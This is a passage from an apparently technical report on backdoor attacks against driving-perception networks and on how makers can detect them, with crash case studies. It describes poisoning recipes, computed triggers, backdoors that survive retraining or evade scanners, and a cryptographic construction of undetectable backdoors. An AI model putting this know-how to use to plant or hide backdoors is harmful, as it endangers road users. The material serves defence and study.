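A mark on a real sign appears to change size and position as the car approaches, which can make a backdoor less reliable. In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) avoided this by adding the mark to the signal between the camera and the computer. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their traffic sign network classified 91% of clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time. This requires hardware attached to the vehicle, but someone looking at the sign would see nothing unusual.

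### Retraining a finished network without its data

Gu and colleagues used the original training images in the first part of the loss. Liu, Ma and colleagues instead generated substitutes from the network itself. Their program starts with a neutral image and adjusts its pixels until the network assigns it to a particular class with near-total confidence, then repeats this for every other class. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the real objects, but retraining on them preserves most of what the network had learned.

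The researchers also computed the trigger from the network instead of choosing an arbitrary picture. The computed pattern has a strong effect on a few neurons, so retraining mainly has to connect those neurons to the attacker's label. Retraining the network to respond to an arbitrary logo, which affects many neurons weakly, changes many weights and damages ordinary performance.

On a face recognition network, the method reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and produced the attacker's label on 95.5% of the original faces when they carried the trigger. Fine-tuning on new, marked photographs without the computed substitutes reached only 36%, because it changed the weights too little to override what the network had already learned about the original faces.

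Liu, Ma and colleagues also tested a network that steers a car in a driving simulator. The second part of the loss contained a steering command instead of a class label, so that the network would learn to turn slightly right whenever a certain picture appeared on a roadside billboard. Steering commands ran from −1 to 1, and the squared steering error on ordinary road was 0.018 both before and after the retraining. With the billboard in view, the error rose to 0.393. The car turned right when the billboards came into view and eventually left the track.

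A small error in one frame can matter a great deal because it changes the car's position and therefore what the camera records next. The evidence comes from only one network in a simple simulated environment, and the paper shows example runs but reports no crash rate. However, preparing the trigger and the substitute data took less than two hours on a laptop, and the retraining took two minutes.

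An attacker can even make the altered network look better than the original. When the researchers added the public evaluation data to the retraining, the altered version of one widely used image network scored 2.7 points higher than the original and responded to the trigger 99% of the time. It scored higher because it had been trained on the test images, but a developer comparing downloads might well prefer it.

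### Objects that vanish, appear or change class

A detector that outputs a box and a label for every object gives an attacker more ways to cause harm. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes three errors: a wrong label on an accurate box, a missed object, and a "ghost" object where there is nothing. An attacker can cause all three by editing the training labels. Changing the class on a box trains the detector to mislabel the object, deleting the box trains it to miss the object, and adding a box around the trigger trains it to report an object that isn't there.

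In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried these edits on two detectors and two collections of everyday photographs, usually with "person" as the class to be invented, substituted or removed. Inventing a person was easiest, succeeding at least 95.4% of the time in every test, because the network only has to memorise what the trigger looks like. Making a person vanish worked 55.3% to 80.0% of the time, since the trigger has to cancel out the evidence of a plainly visible person. Relabelling the object next to the trigger worked 59.4% to 88.2% of the time. A single trigger in the corner could also relabel everything in the image, though less reliably.

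Retraining can alter the bounding box as well as the label. A poisoned detector can draw a box of the wrong size around a marked vehicle and change the confidence it reports, while its accuracy on unmarked vehicles hardly drops. Software that estimates distance partly from the box's size could then misjudge how far away the vehicle is. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a single backdoor can relabel, remove and invent objects across a whole scene, and gives *Detector Collapse* (2024) as an example.

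Success rates for relabelling can be misleading. A detector may draw two boxes around one stop sign, one labelled wrongly and one correctly. Most studies count this as a success, although the driving software still receives the correct label. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often a detector still found the true class.

They compared ordinary data poisoning with an attack that changes the loss as well. In place of $\alpha$, the stronger attack uses the form

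$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{det}+\lambda\,\mathcal{P}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{det}$ is the detector's normal loss on the partly poisoned data and $\mathcal{P}$ is a penalty that rises when the network gives a marked object a high score for its true class. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is absent for unmarked objects, so it mostly leaves them alone. An attacker needs control of the training code to add it.

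The table gives their results for relabelling traffic signs with four detectors. In each cell, the first figure is how often the detector reported the attacker's label, and the second is how often it still reported the true one.

| Detector | Data poisoning only | With the added penalty | With the penalty, on photographed physical markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25% / 34.46% | 96.41% / 6.75% | 85.16% / 44.41% |
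| Faster R-CNN | 95.74% / 85.74% | 97.77% / 4.12% | 89.80% / 26.79% |
| DINO | 94.05% / 5.77% | 95.74% / 2.00% | 81.54% / 18.53% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57% / 3.14% | 91.97% / 7.54% | 67.66% / 30.90% |

The problem is clearest on Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that Gu and colleagues had used. Data poisoning made it report the false label on almost every marked sign, but it also reported the true label on 85.74% of them. On YOLOv5, plain data poisoning worked better than the stronger attack, both on the dataset and on the photographs. An attacker who can only alter data may therefore fail on one detector and do very well on another.

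Making detectors miss signs depended more on the attacker's control of the training. With data poisoning alone, the success rate ranged from about 4% to 94%, depending on the method and the detector. With the penalty, it ranged from 92.95% to 97.75% on dataset images with the marker in a fixed position, and from 59.59% to 85.16% on photographs of physical markers.

The penalty lowered the detectors' mean average precision on clean signs by between 1.3 and 3.1 points in the relabelling tests. This score combines how well a detector finds objects with how well it classifies them. The right value of $\lambda$ varied between detectors. FCOS and DINO behaved much the same for values from 0.001 to 10, but on YOLOv5 values above 0.01 noticeably changed the balance between clean performance and the success of the attack.

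Outside the laboratory, the trigger's position can also stop a backdoor from working. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to respond to a trigger in the top-left corner of the image, then tested the trigger at 144 positions, where it succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. Training with an everyday object, shown at many sizes, positions and angles, made the backdoor work across much more of the image. If a sticker tested in one place has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network is clean. Even if the sticker does activate a backdoor, the test does not show that the backdoor would work from a moving car.

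### Lane markings and predicted traffic

The same two-part loss applies to lane detection, where the network outputs the positions of lane lines instead of a class label. The attacker supplies false positions for images that contain the trigger. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the detected lane lines vanish, shift sideways by 60 pixels, or rotate by 9 degrees. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used triggers that would look normal on a road, such as a patch of mud or a traffic cone.

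Across four networks, the attack's average success rate was between 66.5% and 76.4% on a dataset of mostly city driving, and between 80.7% and 95.4% on a simpler highway dataset. For shifted and rotated lanes, the researchers measured success as the share of lane points that landed within 20 pixels of the intended place. Untampered networks placed about 70% to 86% of points correctly on the city images, so on three of the four networks the attack placed false lanes nearly as accurately as an untampered network places real ones. Clean accuracy on the city images fell by between 0.8 and 3.1 points.

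The sideways shift succeeded 57% of the time on 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, taken by day and by night. Simulated rain, blur and partial obstruction reduced that to between 45% and 49%. The researchers had not retrained the network on images from these roads, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Some newer driving systems use a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of the camera video, and a second network that plans the car's path from that prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned only the world model. In 5% of its training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames but not the next four. The world model learned to leave such riders out of the frames it predicts.

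When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the altered model left the rider out of its predicted future 92.5% of the time. The planning network, trained only on correct driving data, planned to keep going in 90.3% of cases where it should have slowed, yielded or stopped. Both failures occurred together in 86.2% of cases. The test recorded planned paths without a vehicle driving them, so it did not measure a collision rate.

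Unlike a sticker on a sign, the trigger for this backdoor is a rider, who is also the likely victim. Once the network is in use, the attacker does not have to place anything on the road, because any rider who looks similar enough could set it off. An engineer would also find no false class label, because the error is in the predicted video and the numbers passed to the planner.

Even the movement of other cars can be a trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes end-to-end driving networks that behave unsafely when nearby vehicles move in a particular pattern, and reports experiments on five such networks. Searching single images for suspicious marks would miss such a trigger.

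### What survives honest retraining

Makers retrain their networks regularly, but this may not remove a backdoor, even with plenty of correct data. When a training program adjusts a weight, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the signal that passes through that weight. Neurons that are inactive on ordinary images send no signal, so training on clean data does little to change the weights leading out of them.

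Gu and colleagues tested whether the alteration would survive retraining by an unsuspecting developer. They took an altered American traffic sign network, kept its convolutional layers, and trained new final layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. This network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger mark. A network built the same way from an unaltered American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that responded to the mark in the altered American network still became active when the mark was in view.

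The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop, 25%, from a strengthened version of the attack. Before the Swedish retraining, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on marked ones, the latter 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. A factor of 100 reduced accuracy on marked signs to 30.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 59.4%, so the more damaging attack was again harder to conceal.

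After retraining, the trigger still reduced accuracy but no longer made the network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The new final layers had not been trained to link the trigger to that error, and the Swedish network had different classes. An attacker who wants one particular error would probably have to plant it after the last major retraining, or design it for the new classes.

Chan and colleagues found that whether an attack survives fine-tuning depends on the kind of error it causes. They poisoned two detectors using a large set of photographs, then fine-tuned them on a smaller, clean set. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN, then on YOLOv3. The figures before and after fine-tuning come from different test images, so small differences between them mean little.

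| Effect of the trigger | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a person | 95.4% / 95.8% | 93.8% / 92.1% |
| Makes a person vanish | 80.0% / 57.4% | 63.0% / 50.9% |
| Relabels a nearby object as a person | 62.8% / 59.4% | 18.1% / 17.6% |
| Relabels every object as a person | 47.4% / 48.5% | 13.9% / 14.5% |

Relabelling depends on both the trigger and what the network has learned about the original object, which fine-tuning changes. After fine-tuning, the trigger still made the network label 38% of cars as persons, but only 5% of televisions, a class that the two collections define differently. A carmaker's old and new road images are likely to resemble each other more than these collections do, so the low averages in the table may understate how often the trigger would still work in a vehicle after fine-tuning.

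More recent attacks have also survived retraining on clean data. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their altered traffic sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, very little data by a carmaker's standards, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40% of signs marked with the trigger. Liao and colleagues retrained one of their lane detection networks more thoroughly, with 50 full passes over clean data, but the success rate of the sideways shift fell only from 74.19% to 63.68%.

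## Testing a network for lost accuracy, confused classes and hidden triggers

A backdoor can survive honest retraining, so a maker has to test each network before releasing it. Testing with ordinary labelled images is enough to find lost accuracy and confused classes. Finding a backdoor requires different tests, because those images will almost certainly not contain its trigger.

### Counting mistakes class by class

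Testing starts with a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the network can give. Each cell holds the number of objects of that class that received that label. The diagonal cells hold the correct answers, and overall accuracy is their sum divided by the total number of objects. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy but very different matrices.

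In a hypothetical test on 10,000 objects, including 1,000 pedestrians, the original network is right 97% of the time in every class. An attacker produces two altered versions. Network A is right 95% of the time in every class. Network B is still right 97% of the time on cyclists, vehicles and background objects, but recognises only 770 of the pedestrians.

| True class | Objects | Original: correct | Network A: correct | Network B: correct |
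|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,000 | 970 | 950 | 770 |
| Cyclist | 1,000 | 970 | 950 | 970 |
| Vehicle | 6,000 | 5,820 | 5,700 | 5,820 |
| Background | 2,000 | 1,940 | 1,900 | 1,940 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Both altered networks score 95% overall, but A misses 50 pedestrians and B misses 230. The full confusion matrix would also show how B labelled those 230 people. If it labelled most of them "cyclist", it confuses two kinds of road user, but if it labelled them "background", it fails to recognise them as road users. Overall accuracy and per-class accuracy can't distinguish these two faults.

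The test set needs enough objects in each class. With 1,000 pedestrians, chance alone would move the original network's 30 misses up or down by about 5, so it cannot explain B's 230 misses and probably doesn't explain A's 50. With only 50 pedestrians, the original would miss one or two and A two or three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Having too few examples of one condition can also hide a failure within a class. A network that fails only on pedestrians at night can still have a good overall pedestrian score if most of the test images show daylight.

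Per-class results would also have exposed the bomb-trigger network that Gu and colleagues trained, because its accuracy on clean speed limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for a network without the backdoor. A customer needs that baseline to notice the drop, and someone who has outsourced the training may not have it.

The same check would have missed their digit networks. The researchers trained 90 of them, each to misread one marked digit as another, and the error rate on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network. In the network that read every marked digit as the next one up, the error rate on clean images rose most for the digit 4, from 0.20% to 0.40%, or two extra mistakes per thousand.

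### How much an error-free test proves

Suppose a network labels $n$ stop signs without a mistake. If its true error rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. If a network classifies 1,000 stop signs without a mistake, its error rate is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 signs without a mistake. The tests must be independent, and thirty frames of the same sign from a single approach are closer to one test than to thirty.

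The rule applies only to scenes like those in the test images. Suppose a trigger works every time but appears on only one stop sign in a million. A tester who collects signs at random needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger is a sticker that the attacker has not put up yet, no existing footage contains it. Because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, the network can then pass every test and still fail at nearly every sign the attacker marks.

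### Comparing the network with a trusted copy

A maker that has kept a trustworthy copy of the network can look for changes instead of mistakes. If it has access to the weights file, it can simply compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compare it with the original's. But a hash of the stored file does not cover the copy in working memory, and some devices give no access to the weights at all.

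*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a test that needs only the network's output labels. Before release, the maker chooses a secret set of images, called markers, and records the original network's label for each. Later, the maker sends the same images to the network in the device. If the original always gives the same image the same label, a single different label proves that the network has changed.

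If each marker has a probability $p$ of changing its label, a set of $s$ markers detects the tampering with probability $1-(1-p)^s$. Ordinary test images make poor markers because attackers try to keep their labels unchanged. The researchers instead looked for images near the border between two classes, where a slight change in the weights can change the label. One of their methods randomly changes the original network's weights and keeps the test images whose labels change. Another alters test images just enough for the network to assign them to a different class. The simplest generates images of random black and white pixels, which look nothing like the training data, so an attacker has no reason to preserve their labels.

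On a digit network with a backdoor, about 5% of ordinary test images changed label, compared with about 45% of the random-pixel images. To detect the change with 99% probability, a maker would need about 85 ordinary images but only 8 random-pixel ones.

Le Merrer and Trédan set weights below a chosen threshold to zero in five large image networks, and their markers did not detect the smallest changes, made at the lowest threshold. They did not test single flipped bits, so it is unclear whether markers would detect a backdoor that depends on one.

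A changed label is not evidence of malice either, because fine-tuning and compression also changed the markers' labels. The maker therefore has to record new answers for every release. The comparison also depends on the reference copy being clean. If an outside trainer planted the backdoor before the maker saved its copy, both networks contain it and every marker will match.

### Reconstructing the trigger

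Without a clean reference, a defender has to search the suspect network itself. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this by trying to reconstruct the trigger. The idea is that making a clean network classify stop signs, warning signs and everything else as "speed limit" requires changing a large part of each image, while a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor.

For each class $c$, the program looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image:

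$$\min_{m,\,r}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}((1-m)\cdot x_i+m\cdot r),\,c\big)+\lambda\sum_{k}m_k$$

Here $r$ is the pattern on the patch. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel $k$, which sets how much the pattern covers the original image there. The first term falls as more images receive label $c$, and the second penalises large patches, with weight $\lambda$. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. With only three classes of sign, there would be few other patches to compare it with.

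Searching an object detector this way takes far longer because the detector labels many boxes in each image, and the trigger could affect any pair of classes. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), scanners made for whole-image classifiers needed an average of 50 hours per detector. ODSCAN, a scanner made for object detectors, takes a few hundred seconds. It first picks the most suspicious pairs of classes, then concentrates on the boxes whose scores are already moving towards the wrong label.

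Finding a patch that causes misclassification does not prove that someone planted a trigger. A clean network can learn shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow, and a patch can exploit them. Such patches can succeed more than half the time in clean detectors, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because the success rate alone cannot separate the two, ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in the false label.

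### Blending images and watching the output

STRIP, another 2019 method, tests an image instead of a network. It blends the suspect image with several unrelated clean ones and records the network's class probabilities for each blend. A normal stop sign blended with a lorry or a tree usually produces uncertain, varying predictions. If the image carries a trigger that overrides everything else, the network still predicts the attacker's label for the blends.

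Entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. With four equally likely classes, $H$ is 2. If one class has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24. Unusually low entropy across many blends suggests a trigger.

The method needs an image that contains the trigger, so a maker can use it before release to screen images it already holds, such as suspect training data, but not to show that a network is clean. It also relies on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. A backdoor that responds to a sticker only on stop signs might stop working once blending obscures the sign, and the image would then pass the test as normal.

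*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the same approach for object detectors. Disturbing an image normally shifts the boxes or their scores, but a detection caused by a trigger often stays the same. The survey also warns that many defences made for classifiers work poorly or fail when used unchanged on detectors.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Gu and colleagues identified the neurons that respond to their trigger by comparing images with and without it. A defender usually has only clean images, which don't activate those neurons.

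Several teams in the TrojAI programme therefore looked for traces in the weights. They collected networks known to be clean or tampered with, computed statistics such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and trained a second program on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. Another team examined only the last layer. If a trigger makes the network assign every kind of object to the attacker's class, the weights leading to that class tend to have an unusually large sum.

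Checking a network this way is fast once the second program is trained, and it needs no test images. But the defender must first obtain or build many comparable networks, perhaps more than a hundred, which is expensive for large perception systems. The check produces a suspicion score but doesn't identify a trigger that an engineer could test. Reese and colleagues report that detection becomes harder as networks grow, because the attacker can spread the change over more weights.

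### Results from the TrojAI programme

The American intelligence research agency IARPA launched TrojAI in 2019 to develop and compare such methods. Its testers trained 19,264 networks for many tasks, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the competing teams' detection programs on networks the teams had not seen. They mostly reported results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

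Two rounds covered object detectors. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, while the February 2023 round used more varied designs and data.

| Method | AUC, August 2022 | AUC, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (ODSCAN and a variant) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Linear classifier on the weights, best version | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Statistics of each layer's weights | Not reported | 0.75 |
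| Confusion matrices from images with possible triggers | Not reported | 0.76 |

The linear classifier matched trigger reconstruction when the networks resembled one another. In the later round, where the networks varied, the classifier did little better than guessing, while trigger reconstruction still did well. The later round is the better guide for a carmaker, because its perception network probably differs from all of these more than they differ from each other.

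A scanner's false-alarm rate depends on the score the user sets as the threshold for an alarm, so an AUC does not give it. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge throughout the programme, partly because of the accidental shortcuts in clean networks. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare tampering is. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of tampered networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the networks have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% would be. A maker would then need a second way to investigate each alarm, such as reconstructing the trigger so that engineers can test it.

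The programme mostly tested backdoors whose triggers work nearly every time, while a sticker seen from a moving car may work much less often. Reese and colleagues tested how less reliable triggers affect detection in language networks. In one round, the best four detection programs had a perfect AUC against reliable triggers, but their results varied widely against less reliable ones, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. In another round, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Nobody ran the same comparison on the object detectors.

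### Detecting backdoors that affect a whole scene

ODSCAN assumes that a trigger turns one class of object into another. A backdoor that makes the detector miss every object, or report many that aren't there, breaks that assumption. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tests a scanner called DistScan on such attacks.

Before a detector reports its final boxes, it produces a large number of candidates and discards most of them as duplicates or too weak. On clean images, the mix of classes among an honest detector's candidates resembles the mix in its training data. If 10% of the labelled training objects were bicycles, roughly 10% of the candidates should be too. Training in a backdoor disturbs this balance, even when no trigger is present. DistScan measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

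$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c\log\frac{Q_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{P_c+Q_c}{2}$$

$P_c$ is the share of candidates in class $c$, and $Q_c$ is that class's share of the training objects. $D$ is zero when the two shares are equal for every class, and the scanner raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

The researchers trained 288 detectors on everyday photographs, covering the twelve combinations of two network designs, two datasets and three kinds of attack. They compared DistScan with ODSCAN and MIA, a scanner that checks for disagreement between two parts of a Faster R-CNN detector and so applies to only six of the combinations.

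| Scanner | Tampered detectors caught | Clean detectors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | 83% to 100% | None in eleven combinations, 5.6% in one |
| MIA | 0% to 89% | 0% to 67% |
| ODSCAN | 0% in all twelve | 0% in all twelve |

ODSCAN raised no alarms, false or otherwise, so its strong TrojAI results are a poor guide to how well it detects attacks of a different form. A further test used 360 more detectors and included attacks that invent, relabel or remove objects. The average AUC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

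DistScan's own figures are best cases because, for each scanner, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors they were testing. Each false alarm rate also comes from only 18 clean detectors. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, a scanner that raised no false alarms on those 18 could plausibly have a true rate of up to 15%, before allowing for the favourable threshold.

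DistScan's accuracy also depends heavily on its settings. It ignores candidates whose confidence is below a small cut-off. Raising this cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 for Faster R-CNN on the larger dataset reduced the share of detectors it classified correctly from 95.37% to 67.59%. The defender must know how often each class appeared in the training data, and if the maker outsourced the training, those figures may come from the person who planted the backdoor.

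Researchers have already defeated some detection methods with backdoors designed to avoid the signs those methods look for.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners cannot catch every backdoor, because an attacker who controls the training can plant one that no efficient test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), assuming that the defender has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

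Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker builds such a check into the network. It reads some of the fine detail in an image as a signature on the rest of the image. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's label, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one image on which the two networks differ, a defender who can only submit images and read the results would have to forge a signature. In symbols, for every efficient test $T$,

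$$\Big|\Pr\big[T \text{ raises an alarm on } F_{\Theta^{adv}}\big]-\Pr\big[T \text{ raises an alarm on } F_{\Theta^{*}}\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon(k)$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks towards zero extremely quickly as the key length $k$ grows. Any test that catches the altered network would therefore flag the honest one almost equally often. This holds for any original network, provided that secure signature schemes exist.

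A defender who can read the weights might notice the added signature check. For this case, the researchers proved a narrower result, which covers two simple kinds of network whose first layer has random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a subtly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would mean solving a problem believed to be intractable. For one kind of network, that problem is continuous learning with errors, which is related to the mathematics of some modern encryption. For the other, it is sparse principal component analysis, the search for a faint pattern in random data.

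Neither proof shows that ordinary sticker backdoors in a vehicle's CNN are undetectable, and the TrojAI results show that defenders can find many of them. A signature trigger would also be hard to use on a road, because the attacker has to compute precise pixel values for each image, and a sticker photographed from a moving car could not reproduce them reliably. An attacker who can alter the signal between the camera and the computer, as Oyama and colleagues did, would come closer to reproducing them.

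## Tracing a wrong label to a hazard on the road

No test rules out every backdoor, so a defender also has to work out what a wrong label would make the car do. Some wrong labels are harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that encounters an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network misclassifies it as a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

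A wrong label can be traced to a hazard using a chain from ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards in vehicles where nothing has broken. The network has a weakness, something in the scene sets it off, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. With a backdoor, the weakness lies in the altered weights, and the trigger is the thing in the scene that sets it off. Whether the car becomes dangerous depends on what the planner does with the label and how much road is left when the error is corrected.

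### What a late reaction costs

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ when its software decides to brake. The brakes take a time $t$ to respond and then slow the car at a constant rate $b$. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d_{stop}=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act and 16.1 m while they slow it, about 23 m in all. If the car first reacts at a shorter distance $d$ from a standing pedestrian, it hits them at

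$$v_{hit}=\sqrt{v^2-2b\,(d-vt)}$$

as long as $d$ is more than the 6.9 m it covers during the delay. Below that, it hits them at full speed.

| Distance at first reaction | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops with 17 m to spare |
| 20 m | Hits at about 22 km/h |
| 15 m | Hits at about 35 km/h |
| 10 m | Hits at about 45 km/h |
| Under 7 m | Hits at 50 km/h |

When a pedestrian is 40 m away, the car has 17 m to spare, which it covers in 1.2 seconds. If the network mislabels the pedestrian but corrects itself within that time, the car still stops before reaching them. If the wrong label lasts two seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 31 m, which leaves 0.6 seconds for the correction.

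### A road user dismissed as background

If the network labels the pedestrian as background, the planner has nothing to avoid and the car keeps its speed. The pedestrian suffers most of the harm. If the missed object is a stopped lorry, the car's passengers are in danger too.

Another sensor may still detect the obstacle, but this safeguard is weaker for a stationary object than for a moving cyclist. Radar also picks up overpasses and bridge supports. Makers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking when only radar detects a stationary object, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

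One of these crashes happened at night in Philadelphia in March 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free level 2 mode was travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. It hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, and the drivers of those two cars died. The Ford's camera system detected no threat. The software that combines radar and camera data registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely from the radar signal, but its confidence in the threat was too low to request braking. By then the Ford was about 13 m away, too close for braking to make much difference.

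The NTSB concluded that handling a stationary car at night and at highway speed was probably beyond the system's capabilities. It did not attribute the crash to a wrong label. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, so the human safeguard also failed. The crash is still relevant to malicious retraining because it shows that a car may not stop even when a second sensor registers an object the camera has missed.

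A recognition error caused a much milder crash in May 2025. A Rivian R1S, also driving at level 2, hit the vehicle ahead at 6 mph (10 km/h) in stop-and-go traffic, and nobody was hurt. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Rivian attributed the crash to a "misclassification" and to the driver's failure to brake. Rivian did not say which label was wrong, but the subject line of NHTSA's reply is *Hands-Free Highway Assist Software May Incorrectly Identify Other Vehicles* (2025). The repair changed how the software classifies objects.

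An emergency braking system that works separately from the driving software could still save the pedestrian. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new light vehicles to avoid hitting pedestrians at up to 45.4 mph (73 km/h). But if the emergency brake takes its labels from the same altered network, it will fail to recognize the pedestrian too.

### A person labelled as something else

If the network detects a person but assigns the wrong class, the planner still has an object to avoid but may predict its movement incorrectly. It might predict that a person labeled as a cyclist will continue along the lane, or that one labeled as an unknown object will stay still. The vehicle then keeps its speed or steers into the space the person is about to enter.

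This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and needed about 43 m to stop, by the formula above.

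The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the system gave the pedestrian and the movement it predicted from each.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
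| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal assigned to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

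Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving sideways across the road. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her measured speed and direction if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

The car planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the pause, the system could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, so it planned only to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Even without the pause, a car that braked at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay would have hit her at about 50 km/h. The car had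 lost most of its chance to save her in the four seconds before the pause, while its labels for her were changing.

Several safeguards could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and found that an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

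After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the updated system classified the woman correctly at 88 m and braked in time. It also recognised her much earlier than the original software had, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

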